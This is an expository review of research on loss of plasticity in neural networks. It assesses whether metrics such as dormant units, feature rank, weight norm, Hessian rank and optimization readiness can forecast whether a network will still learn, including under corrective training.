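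The researchers recorded the metrics in a separate experiment, which needed less computation than the ImageNet one that showed the 12-point fall. Each of its 800 tasks rearranged the pixels of 60,000 handwritten digits in a new random way, and the network trained on each image once per task. The network had three hidden layers of 2,000 ReLU units. Accuracy rose over the first few tasks and then fell steadily. As it fell, the average size of the weights grew, the effective rank of the features dropped and more units died, up to 25% of them at a step size of 0.01.

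Dohare and colleagues also compared training methods on the digit tasks. This is better evidence than a single declining curve, because every method had been through the same number of tasks. Under Adam, about 60% of the units died, the effective rank dropped sharply early on and accuracy fell steeply. A form of normalisation at first gave fewer dead units, a higher rank and better accuracy than plain training, but later it did worse on each of these measures. Time alone would not explain that reversal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is harder to fit into this pattern because it made the decline in accuracy worse but left all three internal metrics about where plain training did.

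A third experiment used a more modern network, with 18 layers, residual connections, normalisation and a penalty on large weights. The network learned to recognise 5 classes of image from the CIFAR-100 dataset, then 10, and so on up to 100. More classes make the problem harder, so the researchers compared it at each stage with a new network trained on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 classes, and by 100 classes accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's. Over the run, the share of units active less than 1% of the time rose quickly and feature rank fell, so the pattern can also occur in networks with the usual safeguards.

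### Agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its training data change as its behaviour changes, even if the task stays the same. Sokar and colleagues studied DQN, which plays Atari video games by predicting the future reward from each possible action. DQN calculates its training targets partly from its own predictions, so the targets move as it learns. With the dormancy threshold set to zero, the percentage of dormant units rose steadily during training. The same happened in a newer Atari agent and in SAC, an agent that controls simulated robots.

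To find out why dormant units accumulate during training, researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels were fixed. When the researchers shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, with a jump at each shuffle. They then trained DQN on a fixed set of recorded games, and dormant units still accumulated. The number fell only when they fixed the targets as well. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs or the length of training. This is relevant to corrective training, which also gives a network new targets for familiar inputs.

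DQN normally takes one gradient step for every four steps in the game. When Sokar and colleagues had it take more gradient steps for the same amount of play, more units went dormant and scores dropped. A lower learning rate reduced both problems without removing them. Making the layers two or four times wider left the percentage of dormant units about the same.

They also tested learning directly by training an agent that had played 40 million frames of the game *DemonAttack*, and had many dormant units, to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. A newly initialised network given the same training kept improving, while the old network got worse and gained more dormant units. This is the closest of their experiments to a correction, but 40 million frames of play change much else in a network, including the size of its weights, so the comparison doesn't show that dormancy was the cause.

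Sokar and colleagues permanently removed the dormant units during training and performance did not change, so the agent's current scores would not have revealed them. *AltNet* (2025) describes something similar in SAC, where weights grew, inactive units became more common and feature rank fell while the agent's rewards initially looked stable. These changes were not necessarily an early warning, because stable rewards do not show that the agent could still learn a new task as well as before.

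Dohare and colleagues found a more severe failure in PPO, a method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. PPO improves an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, while limiting how much each update changes it. The agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot, which got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although the task had not changed. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, feature rank had fallen markedly and the weights had grown steadily.

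Researchers usually stop such experiments at around 3 million steps, just before the collapse began in this one. The collapse was also partly forgetting, since the ant lost a good way of walking and then failed to relearn one. Other agents also accumulate dormant units on unchanging tasks. In *PRIME* (2026), which trains groups of simulated drones to provide emergency communications, the share of dormant units under a multi-agent form of PPO levelled off at 40–45% even when the objective never switched.

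### Feature rank and the collapse of a policy

*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at how PPO agents fail. These agents have a policy network that chooses actions and a critic network that predicts rewards. The researchers trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, trying two activation functions on each robot task. They used the 99% rule on squared values to measure feature rank in the policy network's last hidden layer. Feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot set-ups. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the four robot tasks.

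They also measured plasticity separately from performance, by copying the agents at various points in training and giving each copy the same amount of further training to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error was higher the later in training the copy was made, and for the policy network it rose sharply around the time its feature rank collapsed. So in these runs feature rank fell along with a direct measure of trainability.

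Moalla and colleagues explain the collapse as follows:

1. The sums entering the units of the last hidden layer keep growing during training. Eventually units die and the features lose rank, so the network represents different situations in nearly the same way.
2. PPO limits how far training on one situation can change the policy in that situation. This works only if training on other situations has little effect there. Once the features are nearly the same, every update moves the policy everywhere, and the limit stops working.
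3. The larger changes damage the features further. In the worst case every unit in the layer is dead, and the agent chooses among its actions with the same probabilities whatever is happening in the game.

They give a small mathematical example of the second step, in which two situations share a single working feature. Raising an action's probability in one situation then necessarily changes it in the other, even after PPO has stopped training on the other.

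More passes over each batch of experience made rank fall faster and performance collapse sooner. A penalty on changes in the sums raised the rank and prevented collapse in two games. This makes a causal link between rank and collapse more plausible, although the penalty also reduced the number of dead units, so rank was not the only thing that changed.

Feature rank has problems as a warning in these runs, though. It fell in five games and performance collapsed in three, so in at least two games an alarm based on rank would have gone off with no collapse during the run. Moalla and colleagues say the link holds mainly around the collapse. While rank was high, it had no significant correlation with how far the policy overshot PPO's limits. On Atari the trouble seemed to begin when rank reached single digits, so a developer who waited for that signal might have little time left to respond.

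The order of events also depended on the network measured. In most environments, the critic's rank dropped substantially only after the policy's performance had declined and rewards had become rarer. In *Gravitar*, a game with few rewards to begin with, the critic's rank collapsed before the policy did. A drop in the critic's rank could therefore result from failure in one game and precede it in another.

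### Several metrics on the same runs

Different papers use different networks and formulas, so it is hard to tell from them which metric works best. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) measured several metrics on the same runs, using the ImageNet sequence and the growing CIFAR-100 problem and working from the code of Dohare and colleagues. The plain network again did badly on ImageNet, with 79.0% accuracy over the last 100 of 2,000 tasks. The same network with normalisation and a penalty on large weights reached 88.8%.

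| Metric | ImageNet sequence | Growing CIFAR-100 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant units | Most common in the plain network; near zero under most other methods | 62%, 50% and 19.5% under the three least accurate methods; no more than 5% under the others |
| Effective rank | 92 in the plain network; 257–333 in versions with normalisation and a weight penalty | No consistent order |
| Average weight size | Below 0.13 without batch normalisation; above 0.54 with it | Smallest in the networks with the most dormant units |
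| Largest spectral norm (the most any layer's weights can stretch an input) | Inconsistent; the plain network ranked fifth | Largest in the networks with the most dormant units |

On ImageNet, effective rank put the methods in order, with the plain network far below the rest. But much of that gap is between a network without normalisation and networks with it. Normalisation could raise both effective rank and accuracy without one causing the other, and Robine and colleagues do not report a correlation between effective rank and accuracy.

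Weight size instead differed by architecture. An alarm set at, say, 0.3 would have gone off for all six methods with batch normalisation but not for the plain network, which had the lowest accuracy. Within each group, weight size did not rank the methods consistently. This fits the algebra of normalised layers, whose outputs do not depend on the scale of their weights.

The CIFAR-100 comparison is cleaner because every method used the same architecture and the same penalty on large weights. Across eight methods, the rank correlation between weight size and dormancy was −0.95, so networks with more dormant units had smaller weights, the opposite of the usual warning sign. Robine and colleagues explain that a dormant unit receives no gradient, so nothing opposes the penalty that shrinks its weights.

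Effective rank did not separate the methods on this problem. The curves kept crossing, and six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than their standard errors. Yet Dohare and colleagues had found on the same problem that the plain system lost much more rank than systems with remedies. Dormancy separated the methods better. The three methods with the most dormant units had the three lowest accuracies, and among those three, accuracy fell as dormancy rose. Dormancy was less useful for telling the healthier networks apart, because few of their units were dormant.

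Robine and colleagues prefer their own metric, the firing rate, which is the share of inputs for which a ReLU unit's sum is positive. A rate near zero means the unit is almost always off, and a rate near 100% means it is almost always on. Dormancy counts miss these always-on "zombie units". If p is the firing rate, knowing whether the unit is on gives −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information about the input. That is 1 bit at a rate of 50%, but about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%. Units can duplicate each other, so adding up these amounts overstates what a layer can distinguish.

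On both problems, the spread of firing rates broadly matched the differences in accuracy. In the plain ImageNet network, the first two layers stayed active while later ones almost stopped firing, and an average over the whole network would partly hide this difference. This evidence comes mainly from comparing charts, however. There is also no single firing rate that indicates a healthy network. The most accurate network on ImageNet, at 91.2%, had rates spread from 0 to 100%, and when the researchers forced its units towards a 50% rate, accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

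### From moving together to giving warning

These runs make it reasonable to take the metrics seriously. Dormant units in particular became more common as learning declined in image classifiers, game-playing agents and simulated robots. There is also a clear reason why a dead unit cannot learn. It is harder to show that the metrics give developers information they would not otherwise have.

Training time could produce much of the agreement between the metrics and the decline in learning. If a network's weight norm rises by 1 with each task and its accuracy falls by 0.1 points, the correlation is a perfect −1, but the task number predicts accuracy just as well without any measurement. A better test would be whether, among checkpoints with equal amounts of training, those with larger weights learn less. They may not always do so. Dohare and colleagues describe weight growth in the digit experiment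 as steady, which suggests that weights were already growing while accuracy was still improving. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), weights also kept growing while performance on probe tasks improved.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of tasks suggests. Eight hundred tasks in one run are not 800 independent tests, because each starts from the weights left by the previous one. Repeated runs help account for random variation but provide little evidence about other architectures. Most of these networks are small and use ReLU, and most of the image experiments switch tasks abruptly, which Liu and Mou found exaggerates the decline. Dohare and colleagues ran a small experiment with more gradual changes, altering one part of the input at a time. Error still rose, but the network had only five hidden units and was being trained to imitate one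 with 100.

A working alarm also needs a threshold that developers choose before the trouble starts. Sokar and colleagues chose their threshold for resetting units by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best game scores. That is a sensible way to tune a remedy, but it does not show that the same threshold would predict trouble in another system. Similar readings can also accompany very different amounts of harm. In the CIFAR-100 runs of Robine and colleagues, half the plain network's units were dormant by the end, yet its accuracy was only 2.2 points below that of networks trained from scratch. Most units were also dormant in the network controlling the ant, but the ant could no longer walk.

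A metric can warn of a decline in learning only if it changes before the decline. Feature rank in PPO agents deteriorated before the final collapse, but it also deteriorated where no collapse followed. The main studies mostly plot metrics and performance side by side, and none of them set an alarm level in advance and then checked how well the network learned after the metric crossed it. In a 2026 review of this literature, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether such measurements could reliably predict future trainability.

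## Counterexamples in which the metrics mislead

A plasticity metric can give a false alarm by getting worse while the network still learns well, or it can look healthy while the network loses its ability to learn. Researchers have found both failures by comparing networks that differ in only a few respects and by constructing mathematical examples.

Most of these studies test whether a metric explains loss of plasticity in every setting, which is a stricter standard than a warning has to meet. A metric that fails in some networks could still be useful in others, provided developers know in advance which kind they have.

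### Correlations that change sign

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, trained 128 DQN agents on image classification recast as a game. In the simplest version, the agent saw an image, chose one of ten actions and earned a reward if the action matched the image's label. Other versions used random labels or rewarded only one class. The images were either handwritten digits or small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network and gave the copy 2,000 steps to fit each of ten random functions. A larger remaining error meant lower plasticity.

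Agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity if they saw photographs, but slightly less if they saw digits. The correlation between plasticity and the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign with the type of image. The correlations of plasticity with feature rank and with the share of inactive features changed sign with the reward scheme. All these correlations were weak, and many settings had none.

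Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of these quantities can be the cause. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because another influence that differs between settings can mask or reverse a real effect. The result is better evidence against using the metrics as warnings, since a developer who knew only that the weight norm had risen could not tell whether the network was losing plasticity.

The same paper reports that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated units, so a count of inactive units would not reveal the problem. The paper also describes one case in which such a count would work well. When a small network that had memorised its labels was given new ones, the gradients suddenly grew. Adam's estimate of their usual size lagged, so Adam divided large gradients by a small number and took enormous steps, which left most of the ReLU units dead. Changing two of Adam's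 settings prevented this.

A second experiment points to a less visible kind of damage. It compared a network trained by gradient descent with an identical network whose weights were moved the same distance at each step, but in random directions. Sharpness rose in both, and its largest values grew much faster in the trained network. That network's gradients also began to conflict, so reducing the error on some inputs increased it on others. In the game-playing agents, later checkpoints still made progress on the random functions, but more slowly. A correction applied to such a network might therefore still be possible but need more training steps.

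### Changing only the activation function

Lewandowski and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They took 1,280 images of digits, shuffled the labels for each new task and trained the network for 200 passes through the images per task. They varied only the activation function, which was ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh or the identity. The identity leaves each unit's sum unchanged, so a network that uses it can compute only linear functions. Such a network could still fit the shuffled labels, because a linear classifier for these images has 7,840 weights, many more than the number of images.

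All the networks learned the first few tasks well. With ReLU and leaky ReLU, the error then rose until it was worse than the identity network's. The tanh and identity networks kept learning. A reliable metric would have worsened in the first pair and held steady in the second, but each of the four that the researchers tested had an exception:

- **Size of the weight updates.** It shrank with ReLU but grew with leaky ReLU, although both networks lost plasticity.
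- **Feature rank.** It fell with ReLU as the error rose, but it also dropped early on with tanh, whose error stayed constant.
- **Weight norm.** It levelled off with ReLU while the network was losing plasticity, and it kept growing with the identity, which lost none.
- **Dormancy.** The researchers measured how far activity was concentrated in a few units. It rose with ReLU, as expected. They count leaky ReLU as the exception, but describe its dormancy as "non-decreasing", which could also mean the rise that the dormancy explanation predicts.

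The tanh result is not clear-cut, because that network also lost plasticity over a longer series of tasks. The early drop in its feature rank could therefore be read as a very early warning. But feature rank then stayed constant while learning declined, so it would not have shown when the decline began.

The researchers also tested the effect of raising feature rank. They trained a leaky ReLU network with an added penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of its features, which pushes the features to spread over more directions. Both feature rank and error rose between the fifth and tenth tasks. In other experiments, feature rank often fell under penalties that did preserve plasticity. High feature rank was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for these networks to keep learning.

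Dormant units can also be common in a network that has never been trained. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares agents trained by gradients with agents whose weights change through random mutation and selection. On simple control tasks, the evolved networks had a steady share of dormant units, and an untrained network of the same shape had as many on the same inputs. On one of these tasks, *MountainCar*, the share was high from the start for every method because the inputs barely varied. Developers would need an untrained network as a baseline to interpret such a count.

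The same experiments show that plasticity depends on the training method as well as the weights. One evolved agent kept adapting even though the gradient for its policy had vanished, because mutations still changed its behaviour. Developers could not have corrected that agent with gradient descent.

### The case for curvature

Lewandowski and colleagues tested their own explanation for loss of plasticity, a fall in Hessian rank at the start of new tasks, on digits with rearranged pixels, two image datasets with random labels, and 500 ImageNet tasks. With the nonlinear activation functions, Hessian rank tended to fall as the error at the end of each task rose. It stayed relatively constant in networks that kept their plasticity. In the longer tanh run, Hessian rank fell as learning declined, while feature rank did not change.

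Penalties that preserved plasticity also preserved Hessian rank. One of them, the Wasserstein regulariser, compares each layer's sorted weights with its sorted starting weights, so individual weights can change a lot as long as the overall distribution of values stays similar.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, offer a mechanism. They analyse a simplified network in which the set of units active on each input is fixed, so that the output is linear in the weights being trained. The network's errors on a task are then a sum of separate components, one for each eigenvector of its tangent kernel. If a component's eigenvalue is λ and the learning rate is η, each gradient step multiplies that component by 1 − ηλ. After K steps, what remains of it is

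(1 − ηλ)ᴷ

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component of the error with an eigenvalue of 1 shrinks to about 0.004% of its original size, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 shrinks only to 90%. A component needs an eigenvalue of at least 0.69 to shrink to a thousandth of its original size. If earlier training has pushed most eigenvalues towards zero, most kinds of error will barely change in the steps available. Prakash and colleagues call this spectral collapse. They prove that, after an adjustment for the type of loss, the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues equal those of a standard approximation to the Hessian, which connects their account to Hessian rank.

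The collapse also occurred in ordinary networks. On the ImageNet sequence, a network without a remedy had a broad range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated ones were clearly above zero. Accuracy was higher on tasks that began with more curved directions, both on ImageNet and on rearranged digits. The relationship was less clear across all 20 stages of the growing CIFAR-100 problem, where the tasks also become harder.

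This is the best evidence for any single metric in this group of studies, because it combines a mechanism with results from several benchmarks. But it doesn't establish that the collapse is the cause, and Prakash and colleagues call that claim empirical. They measured the Hessian before each task and accuracy after it, so the collapse had to come first within a task.

As the tangent-kernel formula also implied, progress on a new task depends on whether the task's errors lie in directions with large eigenvalues. Counting those directions does not show whether the errors lie in them.

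### A network that kept its Hessian rank and stopped learning

In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) show that Hessian rank can also miss a loss of trainability. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for 21,000 images of digits, and replaced the labels for each of 40 tasks. Under weight decay, Hessian rank stayed high while accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten labels. With the Wasserstein regulariser, Hessian rank was similarly stable, but accuracy stayed at around 65%.

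They found a contradictory pair of networks for each of five other metrics. In the table, the number after "leaky ReLU" is the function's slope for negative sums. Unit-sign entropy is highest when every unit has a firing rate of 50%.

| Metric | Network that lost trainability | Network that stayed more trainable | What the metric did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sign entropy | Batch normalisation with weight decay | Leaky ReLU (0.3) | Stayed stable in the failing network and fell in the other |
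| Sharpness | Leaky ReLU (0.7) | Leaky ReLU (0.3) | Rose in both |
| Weight norm | Leaky ReLU (0.7) | Leaky ReLU (0.3) | Grew by similar amounts in both |
| Gradient norm | Batch normalisation with weight decay | Wasserstein regulariser | Fell in both, and faster in the trainable network |
| Gradient size relative to weight size | Leaky ReLU (0.01) | Network with identity activations | Fell in both |

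Baveja and colleagues attribute the Hessian-rank case to noise. Curvature describes the shape of the loss surface, but a network learns from small batches of examples, whose gradients only estimate the true gradient. Noisier estimates require smaller steps, or random errors undo the progress. Under weight decay, Adam's effective steps grew from task to task until noise dominated many of them, although the surface was still curved in many directions. The paper then combines gradient noise with curvature volatility, a measure of how erratically sharpness changes, to form its own predictor.

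A single pair can refute the claim that a metric always tracks trainability, but these pairs don't show how often developers would meet such cases. Each setting had only three runs, and the learning rate varied between pairs. Most of the pairs also differ in their activation function or regulariser, which could change a metric's normal level.

The Hessian-rank result in particular seems to depend on the settings. It came from a run with a learning rate of 0.0001, but elsewhere in the paper, Hessian rank did fall during ordinary training with weight decay. The researchers also estimated the rank from the gradients of 100 examples, which Lewandowski and colleagues had found to be less accurate on later tasks, so the true rank may have fallen further than the estimate.

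### A proof with 100 examples

Experiments like these leave open the possibility that a better formula for rank would solve the problem. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues prove that feature rank and tangent-kernel rank can be nearly as high as possible in a network that cannot learn a given task at all. Their regression theorem works for any number of inputs from four upwards. With 100 inputs, the construction is as follows:

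1. Each input is a list of 100 numbers. Input 1 has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, input 2 has its 1 in the second place, and so on.
2. The network has one hidden layer of at least 100 ReLU units. Unit 1 outputs 0.5 for input 1 and zero for every other input, unit 2 does the same for input 2, and the pattern continues up to unit 98. No unit responds to input 99 or input 100.
3. The weights from the hidden layer to the output are all zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.
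4. The correct answer is 1 for input 99, −1 for input 100 and zero for all the others.

The table of features has 98 nonzero singular values, all equal to 0.5. Each is 1/98 of the total, so the entropy-based effective rank is exactly 98 out of a possible 100. The 99% rule on squared values also gives 98 for both the features and the tangent kernel.

Yet gradient descent makes no progress. The gradient for an output weight is the average, over the inputs, of the error multiplied by the unit's activity. This product is always zero, because the error is zero on the first 98 inputs and no unit is active on the last two. The hidden weights have no gradient either, because theirs is multiplied by the output weights. The loss stays at 0.01 for any learning rate and any number of steps.

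The network could never fit inputs 99 and 100, whatever its output weights, because no unit would respond to them and training on the other inputs would not change the weights that connect the units to those two. Setting the output weights to zero only simplifies the algebra.

The same checkpoint can easily learn a very similar task. Suppose the answers 1 and −1 belonged to inputs 1 and 2 instead. Units 1 and 2 would then be active on exactly the inputs with errors, and a single gradient step of the right size would fit all 100 answers. Both tasks use the same checkpoint and inputs, so any metric that ignores the labels has the same value for both.

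A newly initialised network can learn the original task because its units respond to random combinations of inputs. In the theorem, each hidden weight is about 0.14 or −0.14 with equal probability, so each unit responds to about half of the inputs. Roughly a quarter of the units respond to input 99 but not input 100, and another quarter respond to input 100 but not input 99. The first gradient step raises the output weights of the first group and lowers those of the second, so both outputs move towards the right answers. For the other 98 inputs, the increases and decreases roughly cancel.

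At the learning rate used in the theorem, a random network with M hidden units has on average 199/M of its loss left after one step, so about 2,000 units are enough to remove 90% of the loss. Effective rank puts the two networks in the wrong order. It is 98 in the checkpoint that cannot learn the task, but in a very wide random network it would be about 88, because the units' outputs are never negative and so have a large component in common.

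The second theorem concerns classification, with half of the inputs in each class. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is about 98.6, and this time every input activates some units. But each unit in use outputs 0.5 for a single input in one class and 0.01 for each of the 50 inputs in the other, so its total activity is the same for both classes. The push to raise the outputs for one class cancels the push to lower them for the other, and the network does no better than chance. Output weights slightly different from zero would upset this balance, as would ordinary training on small random batches.

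Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues describe their constructions as deliberately stylised. They chose the checkpoint and the labels to suit each other, and they do not show that ordinary training ever leads to such a checkpoint. The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer and metrics that ignore labels, so they do not apply to Hessian rank.

They also don't make a high rank worthless. If all 100 answers in the regression example were random, training could remove about 98% of the squared error on average, so rank would be a good guide to the average task. But a correction is one particular task, and it may depend on the distinction that the network cannot represent.

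### Raising a metric without restoring learning

Prakash and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded high effective feature rank. The term should have prevented loss of plasticity if low rank were the cause, but it did not do so in any of the four settings they tested: rearranged digits, ImageNet pairs, the growing CIFAR-100 problem and a simulated ant walking on ground whose friction kept changing. Combining the term with a penalty on large weights prevented loss of plasticity in all four. The weight penalty alone was enough in most settings but failed on ImageNet, so the rank term seems to help when combined with the penalty.

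Resetting dormant units can have a similar result. Robine and colleagues tested ReDo, Sokar and colleagues' method of resetting units whose dormancy score falls below a threshold. On the ImageNet sequence, ReDo removed most of the near-silent units. But many units then became "zombie units", active on almost every input, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. Someone who looked only at the dormancy count would have concluded that ReDo had solved the problem. On the growing CIFAR-100 problem, ReDo did not keep the units active, and accuracy was lower than in the plain network.

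In *PRIME*, two versions of a new method for training simulated drones both kept the share of dormant units at about 10–18%, but the reward for one of them dropped abruptly about 2.5 million steps into training. The standard method had a higher feature rank than the full version of the new method (9–10 compared with about 7) but performed worse. The paper suggests that noisy activity from dormant units inflated the standard method's rank. Reward is only an indirect sign of plasticity, but developers could not have used either metric to identify which system was working best.

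Metrics can also improve because the measurement has changed. Prakash and colleagues found that dead units became less common as the CIFAR-100 problem grew. This was partly because the test images came from 5 classes at first and 100 by the end, so each unit had more chances to respond to something. They therefore compared the count at each stage with the count in a network restarted from scratch.

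Training a network to score well on a metric makes that metric less informative. If Cursor's engineers rewarded Composer's network for high feature rank, a high reading would mainly be evidence that the reward was working. To find out whether Composer could still learn, they would have to train a copy of it on something new.

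## Tests of whether a metric forecasts later learning

Training a copy of Composer on something new would measure its plasticity directly. A metric could replace that test only if it predicted the result. To check this, researchers have to measure the metric at a checkpoint, train the checkpoint further, and compare the metric with how well the checkpoint learned. Few studies have done this. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues ran the most direct test, and used it to compare older metrics with a new one of their own.

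### Later learning as k-step gain

The outcome they try to predict is k-step gain, the share of the loss that k further training steps remove:

k-step gain = (loss before − average loss after k steps) ÷ loss before

The formula uses an average because each step trains on a random batch of examples, so repeated runs from one checkpoint end with different losses. If the loss starts at 2 and averages 1.5 after 100 steps, the 100-step gain is 25%. A negative gain means training made the loss worse.

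Dividing by the starting loss makes checkpoints at different stages comparable, since one that already does fairly well on a task has little loss left to remove. It can also hide how far a checkpoint still is from the desired behaviour after correction. Suppose 100 steps of corrective training take checkpoint A from a loss of 4 to 2, and checkpoint B from 0.5 to 0.3. A has the higher gain, 50% against 40%, but its final loss is much higher. Gain also measures only trainability, so a high gain on corrective examples would not show that the correction generalises or lasts.

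### Optimization readiness

The new metric, optimization readiness, is the product of two quantities. Let g be the gradient over all the new task's examples, L the loss on them, and ĝ the gradient on one random batch.

- Gradient strength is S = ‖g‖² ÷ L. It is high if the gradient is large for the amount of loss that remains.
- Gradient reliability is R = ‖g‖² ÷ (average of ‖ĝ‖²). It is 1 if every batch gives the same gradient, and close to 0 if the batches mostly disagree.

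The reason for multiplying them comes from working out how much one training step is sure to achieve:

1. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance that the weights move. A step of size η on one batch then changes the loss by at most −η(g · ĝ) + ½βη²‖ĝ‖². The first term is the progress, and the second is the most that curvature can take away.
2. If the batch gradients average out to g, then g · ĝ averages ‖g‖², and ‖ĝ‖² averages ‖g‖² ÷ R. Noisy batches therefore increase the penalty but not the progress.
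3. Dividing by L gives: expected one-step gain ≥ ηS(1 − ηβ ÷ 2R).

The right-hand side is largest when η = R ÷ β, where it equals S × R ÷ (2β). Greater strength increases the progress from a step of a given size, and greater reliability makes larger steps worth taking.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues prove a slightly looser version. For any step size η between 0 and R ÷ β, the expected one-step gain is at least α(1 − α) ÷ β times the readiness, where α = ηβ ÷ R.

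A model with a single weight w is enough to check this. Suppose it outputs w for every input, w is 4, and the task has two examples with labels 0 and 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the two losses are 8 and 0, so L is 4. The two gradients are 4 and 0, so g is 2 and S is 2² ÷ 4 = 1. In batches of one example, the squared gradient averages 8, so R is 2² ÷ 8 = 0.5. Readiness is therefore 0.5.

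For this model β is 1. With a step size of 0.25, α is 0.5 and the theorem guarantees an expected gain of at least 12.5%. Half the time w moves to 3 and the loss falls to 2.5, and otherwise nothing changes, so the expected loss is 3.25 and the actual expected gain is 18.75%. If both labels had been 2, the average gradient would still have been 2, but readiness would have been four times as high, at 2, because the examples would have agreed and the loss would have been lower.

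The guarantee is a limited basis for warnings. It covers only a single step of plain gradient descent. It also depends on β, which developers don't normally know and which can differ between checkpoints, so the checkpoint with the higher readiness doesn't always have the better guarantee. Networks with ReLU units may not meet the smoothness assumption, because the slope of ReLU jumps at zero. The theorem is also less useful for an alarm because it guarantees some progress when readiness is high but doesn't rule out good progress when readiness is low.

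### Ranking checkpoints on held-out tasks

The experiments used two settings that Dohare and colleagues also used: handwritten digits with rearranged pixels, and a regression problem in which the network imitates another network while a single input bit flips every 1,000 examples. In each setting the researchers trained 20 networks, each on its own sequence of tasks, and saved a checkpoint every five tasks, which gave 201 checkpoints per run for regression and 161 for digits.

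They then used 30 regression tasks and 10 digit tasks that were not in the training sequences, each with 10,000 examples. For every checkpoint and task, they computed the metrics and measured the gain after 1, 10 and 100 steps, averaging over 128 repetitions. A metric's score is the share of checkpoint pairs it orders correctly, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Metric | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
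|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Feature rank, entropy-based | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Feature rank, 99% rule | 68.9% | 69.4% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Tangent-kernel rank | 76.5% | 77.9% | not measured | not measured |
| Hessian rank | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

Readiness came first in every column, but part of its one-step lead follows from how it is defined. For a small enough step, the one-step gain is roughly η × S, and S is one of the metric's two factors. The researchers also computed readiness and gain on the same 10,000 examples. The 100-step results are a fairer test, and there the lead on digits is small. Entropy-based feature rank, which uses no labels, was 4.8 points behind at one step and only 2.6 points behind at 100. Even 100 steps is short compared with the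 original training, which took 10,000 steps per digit task and used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. It isn't clear which metric would be ahead by the end of a task.

On digits, a score of 34.6% suggests that checkpoints with more active units usually made less progress, but on regression, more active units went with more progress. A developer could use either relationship, but would have to know beforehand which one applied. The score for feature rank also varied, from about 70% to over 85%. Robine and colleagues had similarly found that feature rank sorted training methods on one image problem but not on another.

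The scoring rule counts a tie as an error, which is a little unfair to some of the older metrics. The regression network has two hidden layers of five units each, so the share of active units can take only 11 values, and the 99% rank even fewer. Many pairs among the 201 checkpoints must therefore tie, and the scores for these two metrics understate how well they order the pairs that don't.

Gain rose quickly over the early tasks, possibly because practice on the first tasks helped with similar ones later, and then gradually declined. A developer who used a freshly initialised network as the standard for healthy plasticity could therefore miss the first part of the decline.

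Labelled examples are often scarce, so Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues repeated the test with less data. On regression, readiness was still the most accurate metric when they estimated it from 10 examples. On digits, its accuracy dropped when they used 1,000 or 100 examples, especially over more steps, and sometimes fell below that of feature rank computed on all 10,000. Readiness was still more accurate than the other metrics when all the metrics used the same amount of data. A corrective dataset might well contain only about a hundred examples, and they would be far more varied than handwritten digits.

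### Whether a metric adds anything to a checkpoint's age

The ranking test omits the simplest baseline, the number of tasks a checkpoint has been trained on. Gain mostly declined after the early tasks, so a rule that always ranked the earlier checkpoint higher might also have scored well.

In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) trained an image network with about 5.5 million weights on a long sequence of ImageNet pairs. Cheng recorded several metrics at the end of each task to test whether they predicted the network's average accuracy on the next ten tasks. The number of tasks completed was already highly predictive of that accuracy, so Cheng first subtracted the part it explained and then checked whether the metrics correlated with the rest.

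The metrics were only weakly correlated with the remaining differences in accuracy. The correlation was 0.034 for dormant units, 0.046 for weight norm, 0.073 for the distance of the weights from their starting values, and 0.089 for Cheng's metric, local redundancy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even the best metric accounted for less than 1% of these differences.

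Even a perfect measure of plasticity would have had a correlation below 1 with those differences, because the pairs came in random order and some, such as two breeds of dog, are harder to tell apart than others, such as an animal and a vehicle. Averaging over ten tasks reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Even so, a developer would have learned little more from an alarm built on these readings than from counting tasks.

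Local redundancy is still interesting because it needs no labels from the future task. Cheng generates 5,000 images of random coloured rectangles and circles, draws a label for each from the network's own predicted probabilities, and measures the average squared size of the gradient without training on any of them. A large value means one small change to its weights could move the network towards many different sets of answers. But networks with higher values also tended to forget more of the previous task, with a correlation of 0.13.

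Cheng also tested whether the metrics could help choose which checkpoint to train further. In each of 120 runs, a network learned to forecast readings from one electricity station and then adapted to another.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Error after adapting |
|---|---|
| Brief trial on labelled data from the new station | 0.1918 |
| Highest local redundancy | 0.1937 |
| Best current performance | 0.1952 |
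| Fewest dormant units | 0.1960 |
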